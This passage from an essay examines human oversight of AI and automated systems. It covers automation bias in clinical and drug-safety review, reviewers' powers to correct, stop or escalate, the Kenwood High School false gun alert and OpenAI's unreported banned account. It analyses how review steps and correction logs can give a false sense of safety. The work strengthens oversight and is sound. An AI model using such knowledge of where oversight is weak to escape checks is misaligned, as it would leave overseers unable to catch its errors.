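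Real checks usually fall between judging independently and confirming the system's answer. In the prescribing experiment, students working without alerts missed 49.1 per cent of the dangerous prescriptions. If an alert system missed 30 per cent of dangerous prescriptions, independent checks would let about 15 per cent of the total through. But the students missed 77.8 per cent of the errors that the system failed to flag, and at that rate about 23 per cent would get through.

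Hiding the software's answer does not guarantee independence, because the software and the reviewer can both fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose half of the hospital stays are reported in short emails and half in long, confusing ones. The software and the reviewer each miss 10 per cent of the stays in the short emails and 50 per cent in the long ones, so each still misses 30 per cent overall. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, both miss 1 per cent of the stays in the short emails and 25 per cent in the long ones. That averages 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if their errors were fully independent. The doctors who reached the AI assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it made this kind of shared error.

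A reviewer who reads only an AI summary cannot independently check for omissions. Suppose software summarizes 1,000 emailed reports that mention a hospital stay and leaves the stay out of 300 summaries. A reviewer who reads the emails and misses 30% of the stays, independently of the software's errors, would miss 90 of those 300, while one who reads only the summaries would miss all 300.

A second reviewer with the same 300 summaries would miss the same stays. Even with full information, a second reviewer may not help if both reviewers see the system's answer first. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a flight-simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

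### Changing the review screen

The most direct remedy is to have the reviewer read the email and record a label before she sees the software's label. Lyell and colleagues similarly recommend that clinicians look for errors themselves and use alerts as an independent check. None of the experiments above had people record an answer before seeing the system's, but the comparisons with unaided work suggest how much this could help. Students missed 49 per cent of the dangerous prescriptions without alerts and 78 per cent when the alerts failed. Of the cancers that the tool missed, the breast-screening readers found 71 per cent when they read alone and 39 per cent when they used it. The real gain would probably be smaller than these differences, because some people would give up a correct answer after seeing the software's wrong one.

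How much time judging first adds depends on how the reviewer worked before. If she already spends six minutes comparing the email with the label, as in the rewritten instruction, judging first mostly changes the order of her work. She needs extra time when her label differs from the system's. If that happens in 5 per cent of reports and takes three minutes each time, it adds an average of nine seconds per report, or about 180 hours a year for the 70,600 reports in the earlier example. If she had been spending 2.4 minutes on each report and now needs six, the change adds more than 4,200 hours a year.

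Each statement in a summary can link to the sentence in the email that supports it, which should make invented or distorted statements quicker to check. To help reviewers catch omissions, the company could also highlight every sentence in the email that no statement links to. If an email has 20 sentences and the summary refers to 12, the reviewer would have eight left to read, which would take 40 seconds at five seconds each.

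None of the experiments tested either kind of link, and the links could backfire. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered what would have happened if the county's software had displayed the information behind each score. Workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. A reviewer could likewise come to trust a linked summary and stop opening the records.

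*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis.

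Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its answer in 30.4 per cent of cases, compared with 25.0 to 30.6 per cent for those who saw the single diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. The benefit of the reasoning therefore probably came mostly from radiologists accepting correct answers more often. Those who saw the list of five did much worse, choosing its first answer in 63 to 80 per cent of cases where that answer was wrong. The comparison is rough because the model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, and the cases it got wrong differed between formats.

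The reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the single diagnosis. The extra text takes about half a minute to read, or nearly 600 hours over 70,600 reports. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) also found that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit to doctors and that more reasoning from the model did not restore that benefit. In drug safety, that half-minute would probably be better spent on the email.

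General warnings take only a few seconds but seem to achieve little. Lyell and colleagues warned every student, and the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong barely changed medical students' diagnoses. The students gave its advice little weight to begin with, so the warnings may have had little reliance to reduce. Warnings seemed to work better in an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on choosing job applicants. Participants told about possible system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, which takes time, and those who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

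Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The design partly resembled that of the earlier trial in Pakistan, but one group also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a green, amber or red light. The group with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without them (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

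A coloured light takes only a moment to read, though a doctor who takes a red light seriously will spend longer on the case. The ratings were a second check by other software, so they too add less protection when their errors overlap with the first system's. If all the models overlook the same kind of hospital stay, the light will be green, and the reviewer may look even less carefully.

Kupfer and colleagues also told some participants that they were responsible for the decision, but this did not make them check more. However, the paper cites earlier flight-simulator research in which holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. The results may differ because people who expect to explain their decisions have a reason to collect evidence as they work, whereas a sentence about responsibility is easy to forget.

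Companies often require a written explanation only when a reviewer rejects the software's answer, which makes agreeing quicker. A fairer rule would require a short note either way. To confirm "non-serious", the reviewer could write down the outcome the patient described, such as "itching stopped after two days, no hospital visit". At 15 seconds per report, this would add about 290 hours a year. To write that note honestly for the Lisbon woman, the reviewer would have to read her email to the end.

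## Authority to correct, stop and escalate

Suppose the reviewer does read the Lisbon email to the end, finds the hospital stay and changes the label to "serious". That corrects one report. But if the stay went missing because a software update now cuts off the last lines of long emails, other reports have the same fault, and she may never see most of them. And if this is the fourth case of jaundice this month, somebody may need to warn doctors, which she can't do from her screen.

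A reviewer would need different powers for different problems. Correcting means changing one output. Stopping means halting the software or holding back a batch of its output. Escalating means taking a case to someone who can act outside the review workflow, such as a safety physician, a regulator or the police. Correcting mainly affects the correction rate, while stopping can also prevent errors in reports that no reviewer would have opened.

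### How a power fails in use

Where Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, reviewers must be able to reverse an output and stop the system. A company can provide both controls and still discourage reviewers from using them.

Suppose a company expects a reviewer to check 80 reports a day, at six minutes each. Confirming a label takes one click, but changing it means writing a justification and sending the case back for recoding, which takes another ten minutes. A reviewer who changes five labels a day loses 50 minutes and finishes about eight reports short of her target. She is allowed to change labels, but she has a reason to let doubtful ones pass. The company could remove some of that incentive by requiring a short note for confirmed labels too, and most of the rest by counting a corrected report as more work than a confirmed one.

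Stopping the software creates far more work. The company in the earlier example receives 100,000 reports a year, or about 400 each working day. Suppose a reviewer notices a third long email with missing last lines. If only a committee can suspend the software, and the committee next meets in two weeks, the faulty version will process another 4,000 reports. In the CIOMS use case on data extraction, the software saved about 20 minutes per report. At that rate, suspending it completely would add about 133 hours of work a day, enough for about 17 people. A shift lead with three people to spare won't do that, even if the procedure allows it. If she can suspend the software for long emails only, say 5 per cent of the total, the extra work comes to less than seven hours a day.

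Outsourcing can separate the person who notices a fault from anyone who can act on it. A contractor's reviewer may be allowed to edit every field of a report, but the client owns the software. She tells her shift lead, who tells the account manager, who tells the client's head of case processing. If each message waits one working day, the software handles about 1,200 more reports in the meantime. The account manager may also be reluctant to pass on bad news about a tool the client has just bought.

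Even a correct and prompt decision can fail to reach the person who acts on it. For example, a reviewer may change a label in one database while the company sends its reports from a second database that still has the old label.

### Nurses who screen hospital alarms

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, gave a group of nurses a narrow power to escalate and a procedure for using it. Its Advance Alert Monitor uses electronic medical records to estimate which patients on ordinary wards are likely to deteriorate. When a patient's estimated risk passes a threshold, a nurse working remotely reviews the record. If she also thinks the patient is at risk, she calls the hospital's rapid-response team, which helps patients who are suddenly getting worse.

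The remote nurse sees the patient's record but does not see or treat the patient. The hospital team can examine the patient and arrange treatment. A protocol sets out whom the nurse calls and what happens next, so she doesn't have to persuade busy ward staff that a computer's warning deserves attention.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the programme as Kaiser introduced it in stages at 19 hospitals. The study compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals that already had the programme with those who reached the threshold at hospitals that did not have it yet. Patients in the programme were 16 per cent less likely to die within 30 days of the alert (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If 100 of every 1,000 such patients would otherwise have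 died, that would mean about 16 fewer deaths.

Hospitals received the alerts, the remote nurses and the response protocol together, so the comparison cannot show how much the nurses contributed to the result. Sending every alert straight to the rapid-response team might have saved as many patients, or fewer if false alarms had worn the team out, or more if the nurses sometimes dismissed alerts about patients who then deteriorated. To measure the nurses' contribution, Kaiser would have had to run the same alerts and hospital protocol with and without them, preferably assigning hospitals at random. The study was also observational, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result despite the adjustment.

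A British study suggests that remote nurses may not be essential. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas where a system sent abnormal vital signs to the rapid-response team, apparently without a remote nurse reviewing them first. Deaths fell from 8.1 per cent of patients before the system (173 of 2,139) to 6.5 per cent afterwards (147 of 2,263). But this was a before-and-after study in one hospital. It also counted deaths among all patients on the wards, while Escobar and colleagues counted them among patients who had reached the alert threshold, so the difference between the two results would not measure how much the remote nurses contributed.

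Alerts don't reliably save lives on their own. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of these systems outside intensive care, found 12 studies that measured deaths. Five reported better survival and seven reported no significant change.

Letting someone away from the bedside decide when to call the rapid-response team may be part of what helps. According to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, hospitals with these teams still fail to rescue some patients, mostly because of problems in monitoring them, recognising the decline or calling the team. In each case, raising the alarm depends on individual staff at the bedside. Kaiser's nurses provide a second route to the team when the ward has not called. A drug company could similarly let reviewers telephone a safety physician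 about any suspected liver injury without first asking a supervisor whose targets the call might disrupt.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers cancelled a false alarm within about two minutes, but armed police still came. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which was connected to the school's cameras, raised an alert about him.

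The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, a joint statement with the county police and a councilman. The first row is Omnilert's account, as reported in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

| Who | What they had | What they could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring team | The camera image | Pass the alert on to the district | Passed it on within seconds |
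| Two district safety managers and a school-safety official with the county police | The alert, with a short video | Validate or cancel the alert | Cancelled it at 7:05–7:06 p.m. |
| The principal | A text message with a link to the video | Contact the district's safety office | Told the school's police officer at 7:17 |
| The school's police officer | The principal's report | Call for police | Called the local precinct |
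| Patrol officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Stop and search people | Began arriving at 7:23 |

Under the district's rules, only its central safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and they notify the police if they validate one. Principals receive the alerts "for awareness purposes", but they can still make a phone call. The cancellation ended the matter inside the alert system but had no effect on a call made outside it.

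Maryland's inspector general for education published findings on the incident in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of them, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the link on a phone and enlarged the video, which investigators thought could lead someone to miss the cancellation text. She told them she noticed the text only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds. Some county police could therefore have known that the alert had been cancelled while other officers were on their way to the school to respond to a reported weapon.

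The district did not seem sure of its own rule. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, then publicly corrected this, saying that administrators are expected to deal directly with central safety staff. The rule may not have been clear to the principal either. District officials told the investigators that principals had received training before the system went live, but there were no attendance logs to confirm it.

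Four students sued the county, the school board, Omnilert and several officials in November 2026. Their claims go further than the official findings, and no court has decided them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the students, summarises the complaint on its page *Omnilert*. The complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer without checking whether the alert was still active, the officer forwarded it, and police handcuffed and searched all four students at gunpoint. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the suit also says that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. The same report says the principal overrode the cancellation, which suggests that she knew about it, contrary to what she told the inspector general.

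News accounts differ on some details. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says that police detained four teenagers and searched one of them, and it places the cancellation after the search. The official timeline and the complaint both place the cancellation well before police arrived.

Omnilert says its system worked as intended because it flagged a possible gun for people to review. In its statement on the lawsuit, the company apologised for the students' fear, said everyone who received the alert had also received the cancellation, and argued that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". County police said in 2025 that their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. The police and the school system declined to comment on the suit.

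Omnilert's rule goes too far if it means that nobody may question a cancellation. The safety staff could cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who can see the gun must be able to call the police. She should also tell them that the safety staff cancelled the alert and why she disagrees, so that the officers know the picture is in dispute.

Afterwards the district retrained administrators and its police partners, told principals to take concerns directly to the head of school safety or the head of schools, and had the police remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year, and the district said it would adopt these recommendations. Sending alerts to fewer people seems the most promising change. Fewer than 1 per cent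 of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so someone else soon cancels most of the alerts a principal receives.

Training and reminders work only if a frightened person remembers the correct route. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. As a more direct remedy, the Lawyers' Committee proposes recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. Such a check during the 7:17 call could have shown that the alert had been canceled 11 minutes earlier.

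### An account that OpenAI banned but did not report

The false alarm at Kenwood reached the police, but a warning at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did not, although some employees apparently took it seriously. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI later confirmed that it had identified the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and banned it for breaking its rules on violence. It had considered telling the police but decided not to.

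The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an automated system had flagged conversations describing gun violence and that about a dozen employees then discussed the account. Some saw a sign of possible real-life violence and urged managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI itself has said that it banned the account and decided not to call the police, but the description of the debate depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

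In both versions of events, OpenAI easily stopped the use of that account. Employees who wanted the police informed had to convince managers, who applied a company threshold. OpenAI said a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the account had not met this standard. It also said reporting people too readily can harm them and invade their privacy. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

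Nobody knows whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting, but the police could have combined it with other information. The RCMP said its officers had been to the family's home before over mental-health concerns, which reviewers at a software company had no way of knowing. If reviewers must be confident that an attack is imminent before they refer a case, they have to settle a question that the recipient of the referral is often better placed to investigate.

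In a letter to the Canadian government later in February, OpenAI said it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria, and it promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

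A lower threshold also means reporting more harmless people to the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff discuss 1,000 accounts a year and that two belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, staff refer ten accounts, including one of the two. Under a looser rule, they refer 200, including both, but they also give the police the names of 198 people who would have hurt nobody, instead of nine. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do next. A quiet check of their records is very different from what happened at Kenwood. The referral should therefore include the conversations and the reviewers' doubts, not just a name and the word "threat".

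### Whom a drug-safety reviewer can reach

In drug safety, the obvious person to receive an escalated problem is the qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV). Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company that sells a medicine in the EU to have a QPPV permanently and continuously at its disposal. The QPPV must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's pharmacovigilance system.

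Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires the company to give the QPPV enough authority to influence its quality system and pharmacovigilance activities, which is weaker than the authority to decide. If she wants to suspend the extraction software and the head of operations replies that no one is available to do the work by hand, the regulation does not make clear whose decision prevails. It does give her some leverage, because the company must keep a master file that describes its pharmacovigilance system and that inspectors can ask to see. The file must cover the computer systems that handle safety information and include an assessment of whether they are fit for purpose. A QPPV who knows that the software omits hospital stays could hardly leave that assessment unchanged.

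EMA's good-practice guidance expects regulators to be able to reach the QPPV at any hour. Neither the directive nor the regulation gives a case reviewer the same access or the power to suspend a tool, so the company decides whether to grant either. A reviewer in a small firm may be able to speak to the QPPV in person, but a large firm's reviewer may work for a contractor on another continent and not know who the QPPV is.

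The company could divide the powers according to how disruptive and how urgent each decision is. A reviewer could change any label to "serious" and phone a safety physician about a possible new danger. A shift lead could suspend the software for one kind of report, such as long emails, for up to two working days. The QPPV or her deputy would hear of every suspension the same day and decide whether to extend it. She would also have to approve any restart, because the software's owner has an interest in declaring the fault fixed. The company would have to write these powers into its contracts with contractors, along with a promise not to charge them for reports delayed by a suspension made in good faith.

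### When overrides make things worse

Reviewers with wide powers can also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. In the primary-care trial described earlier, experts considered most of the clinicians' responses to the language model's advice unjustified. The principal's call at Kenwood replaced the specialists' correct decision with a police response, so it had the same effect as an override, regardless of what she knew.

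In drug safety, the risk depends heavily on whether reviewers upgrade or downgrade a report. The software in the earlier example correctly labels 29,400 reports as serious and wrongly labels 700 others as serious. Reviewers who check these reports correct 441 of the 700. If they also wrongly downgraded 1 per cent of the 29,400, they would add 294 missed serious reports to the 600 that the software had already missed. The company would avoid 441 needless rushed submissions, but the reviewers' changes would do more harm than good overall if a missed serious report does even twice as much harm as an unnecessary submission.

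It would be better to let one reviewer upgrade a report alone but require a second reviewer to agree to any downgrade. Removing the power to override would prevent the damage from wrong downgrades, but it would also leave the Lisbon report labelled non-serious. The reviewers in the example would make 735 downgrades a year, 441 right and 294 wrong. If the second reviewer agreed to 30 per cent of the wrong ones, 88 serious reports would lose their label instead of 294. At six minutes per downgrade, the second check would take about 74 hours a year.

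Requiring a second opinion does not necessarily stop people from disagreeing with the software. The call workers in Allegheny County left about a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated, although closing one required a supervisor's approval. But some supervisors may have approved the workers' decisions without checking them. The second drug-safety reviewer should therefore read the patient's email and record her own label before she learns that a colleague wants to downgrade the report.

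## How a review step can create unwarranted trust

A company that assigns a reviewer to its seriousness software may well conclude that the software is now safer to use. It may then test the software less, or use it on more reports. If the reviewer catches fewer errors than the company expected, patients could end up worse off than if the company had ignored her when it judged the risk. The argument has four steps:

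1. A human review step lowers the risk that a company or regulator assigns to a system.
2. A lower assessed risk permits lighter testing or wider use.
3. The review step removes fewer errors than the assessment assumed.
4. The system and its reviewers together can therefore be riskier than if nobody had given credit for the review.

### How a reviewer lowers the risk rating

In chapter 3 of its report, CIOMS says that a company may consider existing human oversight when assessing an AI system's risk. It also says that the risk should inform how much oversight the system gets. Both rules are sensible, but together they can make a company's reasoning circular. Suppose a company rates its software as high-risk and has reviewers check every label. It then lowers the rating to medium because of the reviewers. A year later, a new manager sees the medium rating and decides that the software needs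 fewer reviewers. The company could avoid this by keeping a separate rating of the software's risk without reviewers, and using only that rating to decide how much review it needs.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes two factors that each increase a model's risk. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision, relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be.

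The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to choose which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Nothing else informs the choice, so the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, which makes the risk high. For Drug B, an injectable medicine, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is also high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch, so the FDA concludes that the model's influence is low and its risk medium.

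Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 50. If a machine underfills the whole batch, the sample will reveal it. If the machine underfills a single vial, there is a 1-in-200 chance that the sample includes it. Otherwise, only the camera system can stop that vial from leaving the factory.

The people who measure the sample at least measure the liquid itself. Neither example has a person reviewing the model's answer, so a drug-safety department has to decide for itself how much to rely on such a review. Under the FDA's definition, only other evidence reduces a model's influence. A reviewer who reads the Lisbon email adds evidence about the hospital stay, but if she sees only the software's extract, she adds none, and clicking "confirm" doesn't reduce the software's influence over the label. CIOMS also warns that language models' convincing mistakes may deceive the people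 who check them.

The FDA does not seem to have finalised its draft. *The FDA* (Davies, 2026) still described it as a draft in February, and the US health department's guidance database still listed it as one in late July 2026. Even the final version would not be binding. The draft includes processing reports about marketed drugs among its intended uses of AI, but notes that companies generally keep their drug-safety procedures on file and show them to the FDA on request, for example at an inspection. If a company has overestimated how much its reviewers reduce risk, the FDA may not find out until it requests those procedures.

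### What a lower rating permits

Under the draft, the FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models and may ask for only minimal information about some low-risk ones. It has taken a similar approach to software that advises doctors. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency is relaxing oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can independently review. Clinicians who review those recommendations may still miss the wrong ones.

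CIOMS also allows the review to shrink as confidence in the software grows, provided that experts check samples of the output. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with people who work with AI. Nearly all of them regarded a person in the loop as the current default, and many expected supervision to loosen. One participant from the energy industry said that, as confidence builds, "we can incrementally release the human". An interviewee in defence surveillance could not do this, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the software is.

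People can become confident in a system without much evidence that it is reliable. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trial of CoSLR, a system that helps researchers review scientific literature. After a short session with it, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in its summaries, without further human checking, at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more, though the correlation was weak (0.30). These ratings were opinions, and no participant had to decide whether to drop a check. The rules clearly permit drug companies to test software less because a person reviews its output, but nobody seems to have counted how often they do.

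### Why the correction log makes software look better than it is

Reviewers probably miss many errors. In the prescribing experiment, for example, students caught only 22 per cent of the dangerous prescriptions that the alerts had failed to flag. A company might not know if its own reviewers did no better, because it often learns about the software's errors from them.

Suppose the software labels 10,000 reports and gets 500 of them, or 5 per cent, wrong. Reviewers check every label, find and correct 40 per cent of the errors, and introduce no new ones. The log then contains 200 corrections, equal to 2 per cent of the labels, and a manager could easily conclude that the software is 98 per cent accurate. But 300 wrong labels go out uncorrected, so even after review the labels are only 97 per cent accurate, which is below the manager's estimate for the software alone.

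The software has the same true accuracy, 95 per cent, in every row of this table:

| Share of errors that reviewers notice | Corrections in the log | Accuracy that the log suggests | Wrong labels that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 96% | 100 |
| 40% | 200 | 98% | 300 |
| 10% | 50 | 99.5% | 450 |

The worse the reviewers are, the better the software looks.

Suppose the company decided in advance that it could replace full review with a 10 per cent sample once accuracy reached 98 per cent. Reviewers who notice 40 per cent of errors correct 2 per cent of labels, so the company appears to meet this condition. With the sample, the reviewers see about 50 of the next 500 errors and correct 20, so 480 wrong labels go out instead of 300. The manager sees no change, because 20 corrections in 1,000 labels is still 2 per cent. If tired or less experienced reviewers later notice only 30 per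 cent of errors, the logged correction rate falls to 1.5 per cent, and the company may take this as a reason to cut the sample again. The expert checks that CIOMS recommends would prevent this only if the experts find errors that the reviewers missed, which they are unlikely to do from the same extract.

The missed errors can also affect the next system. A company may keep its approved labels as training data, much as the machine-translation system described earlier learns from its translators' edits. It may also use them as the answer key for testing a replacement. In the example, the key contains 300 wrong answers. A new system that made no mistakes would disagree with the key 300 times and score 97 per cent. The old system would disagree only on the 200 labels that reviewers had corrected, so it would score 98 per cent, and the company would keep it. The old system would outscore a perfect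 one whenever reviewers noticed fewer than half of its errors.

### When the credit does more harm than the review does good

Whether the whole arrangement becomes riskier depends on how far the company relaxes its demands on the software. Suppose it decides that at most 1 per cent of labels may go out wrong. If it gives its reviewers no credit, it will use the software only when tests show an error rate of 1 per cent or less. If it assumes that reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors, it will accept software that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. But if they really catch 40 per cent, the share that goes out wrong is:

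10% × (1 − 0.4) = 6%

That is six times the limit, and far worse than the tested software would have been with no reviewer at all.

If the company had accepted a smaller increase in the software's error rate, to 1.5 per cent, because it had reviewers, 0.9 per cent of labels would have gone out wrong, which is within the limit. With reviewers who catch 40 per cent of errors, the combined system is worse than the 1 per cent software alone only if the company accepts a software error rate above about 1.7 per cent. The fourth step of the argument is therefore correct that the combined system can be riskier, but this doesn't necessarily follow from the first three steps.

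What the company would have done otherwise also matters. If no available software met the 1 per cent limit, the company might have kept labelling by hand. People might get 8 per cent of the labels wrong, in which case the software would be an improvement even with poor review.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants could leave a prediction to an algorithm or to an equally accurate person. They preferred the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. When they could monitor and adjust the recommendations, this preference rose by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and overall accuracy fell.

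Sele and Chugunova caution that the balance probably depends on the setting, including how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the monitor is, and whether she can see and understand the information behind the recommendation. A drug-safety assessor who has the original email has advantages that the average participant in an experiment lacks. Still, the experiment shows that letting people intervene can make them more willing to use a system without improving its results.

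### Whether patients trust a reviewed system more

The same thing could happen with the people a system is supposed to protect. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine seeking help for a rash that an AI model would diagnose from a photograph. Each respondent made six choices between two versions of the visit, which differed at random in the model's performance, its training data, who had approved it, and whether a clinician was present.

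A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, and FDA approval added 11.1 points. Learning that the AI performed as well as a general practitioner, instead of worse than one, added 19.1 points, so a clinician's presence affected the choice about as much as a real improvement in the software. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern. People did care about performance, and AI that was better than a specialist gained 32.5 points. But they also valued a clinician's presence, even though the descriptions didn't include how often she would catch a wrong diagnosis. Some may have wanted a person there to answer questions.

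Smaller studies had similar results. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about clinical trial documents, patients trusted AI least when it worked without human involvement, and trusted people most when they worked without AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, one participant said that trust would come when the healthcare team "reviews the data collected and agrees" with the AI's recommendations. This patient evidently imagined a team that looks at the data, but a team that only clicks "confirm" would get the same trust without earning it.

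None of these studies included people who report side effects to a drug company. The woman in Lisbon would probably also be reassured to hear that a person had reviewed her report, and she could not know that the reviewer never saw her email.

### Policies that rely on a reviewer, and who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. In his view, because the policies assume that people can, they create a false sense of security, and governments feel free to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. Agencies and vendors can then blame failures on the staff who operate the software.

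One of his cases is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because a judge remains free to disagree with it. Another comes from Detroit, where facial-recognition software led police to arrest the wrong man and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigators may well have been careless, but blaming them draws attention away from the decision to use the software. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on a more ordinary problem, that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

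Green's claim about people's abilities is probably too sweeping. The call workers in Allegheny County often disagreed with the risk score when it was wrong, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed. But Green's proposal does not depend on that claim. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to put their case to the public for approval, rather than simply remove the human overseer. An agency whose reviewers catch errors should be able to produce such evidence.

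A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators could not directly measure the cooling water in a crucial tank. They inferred the level from another tank, which misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

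Elish's account of autopilots is the closest parallel to the risk ratings above. Under American certification rules, she writes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can count as the faulty part. A drug company whose procedure requires a reviewer to confirm every label could likewise say that the software performed as approved and that the reviewer missed the hospital stay. Omnilert defended its software in much the same way after the false alarm at Kenwood High School.

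Operators are not always blamed for accidents. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press covered the accidents, investigators had already traced them to the software after months of inquiry. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A mislabelled case report is usually discovered slowly, if at all, so a public scandal around one reviewer seems unlikely. The reviewer is in more danger from an internal audit, because the log shows her name beside the label but may not record what was on her screen.

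### Reasons to keep the review

The best reason to keep people in the process is that they sometimes catch failures nobody foresaw. A company can test its software only for problems somebody has thought of. Suppose reports arrive from a country that writes the month before the day. The software reads the date of a patient's first tablet as 3 May instead of 5 March, calculates that a rash began before treatment, and drops the drug as a suspect. No test covers this, but a reviewer reading the message might see at once that the dates make no sense. The call workers in Allegheny County likewise protected some children from a fault that the county discovered only later.

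Somebody also has to answer to patients and regulators. Under the FDA's draft, companies remain responsible for safety monitoring and reporting whatever technology they use. A patient who asks why the company recorded her hospital stay as a minor complaint needs to reach someone who can find out why and change the record. This need is a good reason to employ such a person, but it does not justify lowering the risk rating.

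Heavy review at the start is also prudent, because the company does not yet know whether new software will get 1 per cent or 10 per cent of real reports wrong. Reviewers who notice only 40 per cent of the errors still prevent 200 of the 500 in the example. The company makes a mistake when it later treats their log as a measure of the software's accuracy and cuts the review.

Removing the reviewers would not make anyone test the software better, either. The company would save their salaries but might spend none of the money on testing, and then all 500 wrong labels would go out. Some arrangements also make good use of both people and software. Sterz and colleagues describe research in which a program offers a short list of possible answers and the person must pick one. The list is built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. This made joint decisions more accurate for certain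 tasks.

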